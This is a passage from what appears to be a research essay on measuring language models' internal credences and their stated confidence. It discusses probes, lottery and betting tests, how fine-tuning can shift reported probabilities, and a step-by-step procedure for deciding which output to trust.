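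If fine-tuning changed only reporting, it might have a similar effect, shifting activations along a direction for stated confidence while leaving other readings of the model's uncertainty alone. But perpendicular directions don't prove that two quantities are independent, because activations may vary along both directions at once, making the readings rise and fall together across questions. The probe for correct answers also measures success rather than credence. The alignment between the directions for confidence and accuracy depended on the prompt, too. On another measure, which runs from −1 to 1, it peaked at 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem in the same response. Internal readings before and after fine-tuning should therefore come from identical prompts.

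Some evidence supports the familiarity explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models. The two agreed unusually well on a task about humorous misspellings of names, even though the models did rather badly at it. The researchers suggest that confidence may have followed how familiar the names looked, in which case the two measures could agree because both respond to familiarity.

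*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* makes this explanation less plausible for GPT-4o's answers to factual questions. The researchers used several measures to predict when GPT-4o would decline to answer: its token-based confidence, the difficulty of the question, how easily a search could retrieve relevant text, and features of the question's meaning and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other measure. Question difficulty alone therefore cannot explain the model's choices, though the result does not rule out every kind of familiarity.

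### How the tests can go wrong

A model may calculate its bet from a probability it has just written. When Sun and colleagues had the original Qwen3-8B state a probability and then decide in the same conversation, its decisions improved although its stated probabilities were no better. They also trained a version to choose in line with the probability it had just stated, and the benefit was smaller when the model decided without seeing it. Researchers therefore need to ask for the bet in a separate conversation.

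Leaving the written number out of a test may not keep the model from using its reporting scale, because the prompt can still lead it to calculate a rating. In one test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o was instructed to rate its answer from 0 to 100 without writing the rating down, and then to compare the rating with a threshold. A model that follows this instruction is still using its reporting scale.

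Another problem is that training may change how confident the model must be before it answers. In the same test, GPT-4o at 80% confidence would decline to answer half the time even when the instructed threshold was about 46%. Anyone who assumed it followed the instruction would badly underestimate its confidence. Steering the network can also change both confidence and caution. The researchers estimate that about 67% of the effect of steering Gemma 3 27B came from shifting confidence between answering and abstaining, and 26% from changing how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence.

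Fine-tuning can change a model's decisions substantially without using any information about outcomes. Yamin and colleagues trained small models on their own earlier stated probabilities, paired with the choices that followed from them. Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Training reduced that share for every model. If the election model had received similar training, its bets might have changed because it had learned to apply payoffs, even if its credences had stayed the same.

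Bets on urns can detect such changes. A model that handles payoffs correctly should start accepting 2 to 1 when the number of red balls rises from 33 to 34. If it accepts at 17, it may have become keener to gamble, or its credences may all have moved towards 50%. Bets at other odds can separate these possibilities:

| Winnings for each dollar at risk | Red balls needed if the model bets correctly | Red balls needed if all credences follow the election rule |
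|---|---|---|
| $2 | 34 | 17 |
| $1 | 51 | 51 |
| $0.50 | 67 | 84 |

A model that had only become more willing to gamble would need fewer balls than it should at all three odds. A model with squeezed credences would need fewer for the $2 bet and more for the $0.50 bet.

### Recovering a number from a shifted report

Stated probabilities can shift and still indicate how large the model's credences are. If a thermometer always reads three degrees too high, we can subtract three. Likewise, the model's "30%" for Adams still indicates a credence of 10% if only its reporting changed and the researcher knows the rule relating stated numbers to credences.

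Recovery requires a rule that is strictly increasing and the same for every claim. One way to learn the rule is to compare the stated probabilities of many other claims before and after fine-tuning. This recovers the old numbers, which may not have matched the model's credences. Another way is to find reference lotteries that match several claims. If Baker matches 20 red balls and Clark matches 60, but the model states 35% and 55%, a straight-line rule must have a slope of (55 − 35) / (60 − 20) = 0.5 and add 25 points. Two claims are enough to fit a straight line, but more are needed to check that the rule isn't curved.

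Adjusting a model's stated probabilities to fit actual outcomes is different from recovering its internal credences. If the model's credences about elections are wrong, the adjustment that makes its forecasts accurate will not recover those credences.

Undoing a shift also magnifies errors: the election rule halves every gap, so undoing it doubles every error. If the model rounds to the nearest five points, a stated 30% could have been anything from 27.5% to 32.5% before rounding, which corresponds to a credence between 5% and 15%. If it rounds to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up, "Baker" and "Adams or Baker" both become 40%. Even a researcher who knows the exact rule can then conclude only that each credence lies between 20% and 40%.

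Repeating the question sometimes helps. If the model answers "30%" half the time and "40%" the other half, the average of 35% may restore the lost detail. Repetition doesn't help if the model answers "40%" every time.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that some information about internal confidence is lost before it reaches the text. They found that more spread-out scores can preserve a useful ranking, but such scores are not necessarily calibrated. Other outputs may reveal distinctions that the numbers lack. In the answer-or-pass format, the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90 or higher. The format's scoring makes answering worthwhile whenever confidence is above 66.7%, so someone who was at least 90% confident should never pass. No formula applied to the stated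 numbers could have identified which questions the models would pass on.

### A procedure for deciding which output to trust

A researcher could work through the following steps, using separate conversations and the same prompts for the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Test whether fine-tuning preserved the order, using several hundred claims and a baseline for random variation. Continue only if the numbers moved by more than chance and the order did not.
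2. Change the evidence, swap names and ask about opposites. If the order follows the names or ignores the evidence, trust neither the order nor the numbers as a guide to credence.
3. Find the number of red balls that matches each claim, asking in both orders. If the matches are erratic, use the order only for claims that are far apart.
4. Offer bets on urns at several odds, to learn how the model handles payoffs. Then offer the same bets on the claims, with only "accept" or "decline" as possible replies.
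5. Compare the results. If the lotteries and bets both imply 10% for Adams, use the shifted report only after undoing the shift. If both imply 30%, take the new number at face value. If both imply 20%, use that figure, because neither stated number is right. If the lotteries imply 10% and the bets 30%, use the bets to predict the model's choices. Whether its credence has changed then depends on whether comparativism is true.
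6. Where the network is open to inspection, look for an internal state whose alteration changes both the reports and the bets. Check that the method still reads settled facts correctly after fine-tuning before using it to compare credences.

Researchers have tried several of these steps on models, but not the whole sequence. They have measured random variation in stated probabilities, checked whether added evidence moves ratings in the right direction, and had models compare their confidence in pairs of questions. None of these comparisons used lotteries. In betting experiments, Smolin and Wilder described equivalent payoffs in several ways at each of four thresholds. Sun and colleagues used nine thresholds, from 10% to 90%, and tested reports and decisions in separate conversations before and after training. When a model's choices switched only once as the threshold rose, they could compare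 the credence implied by the switch with the stated probability. Steering experiments have changed stated confidence and abstention, but researchers haven't yet used steering to compare a model with its fine-tuned version.
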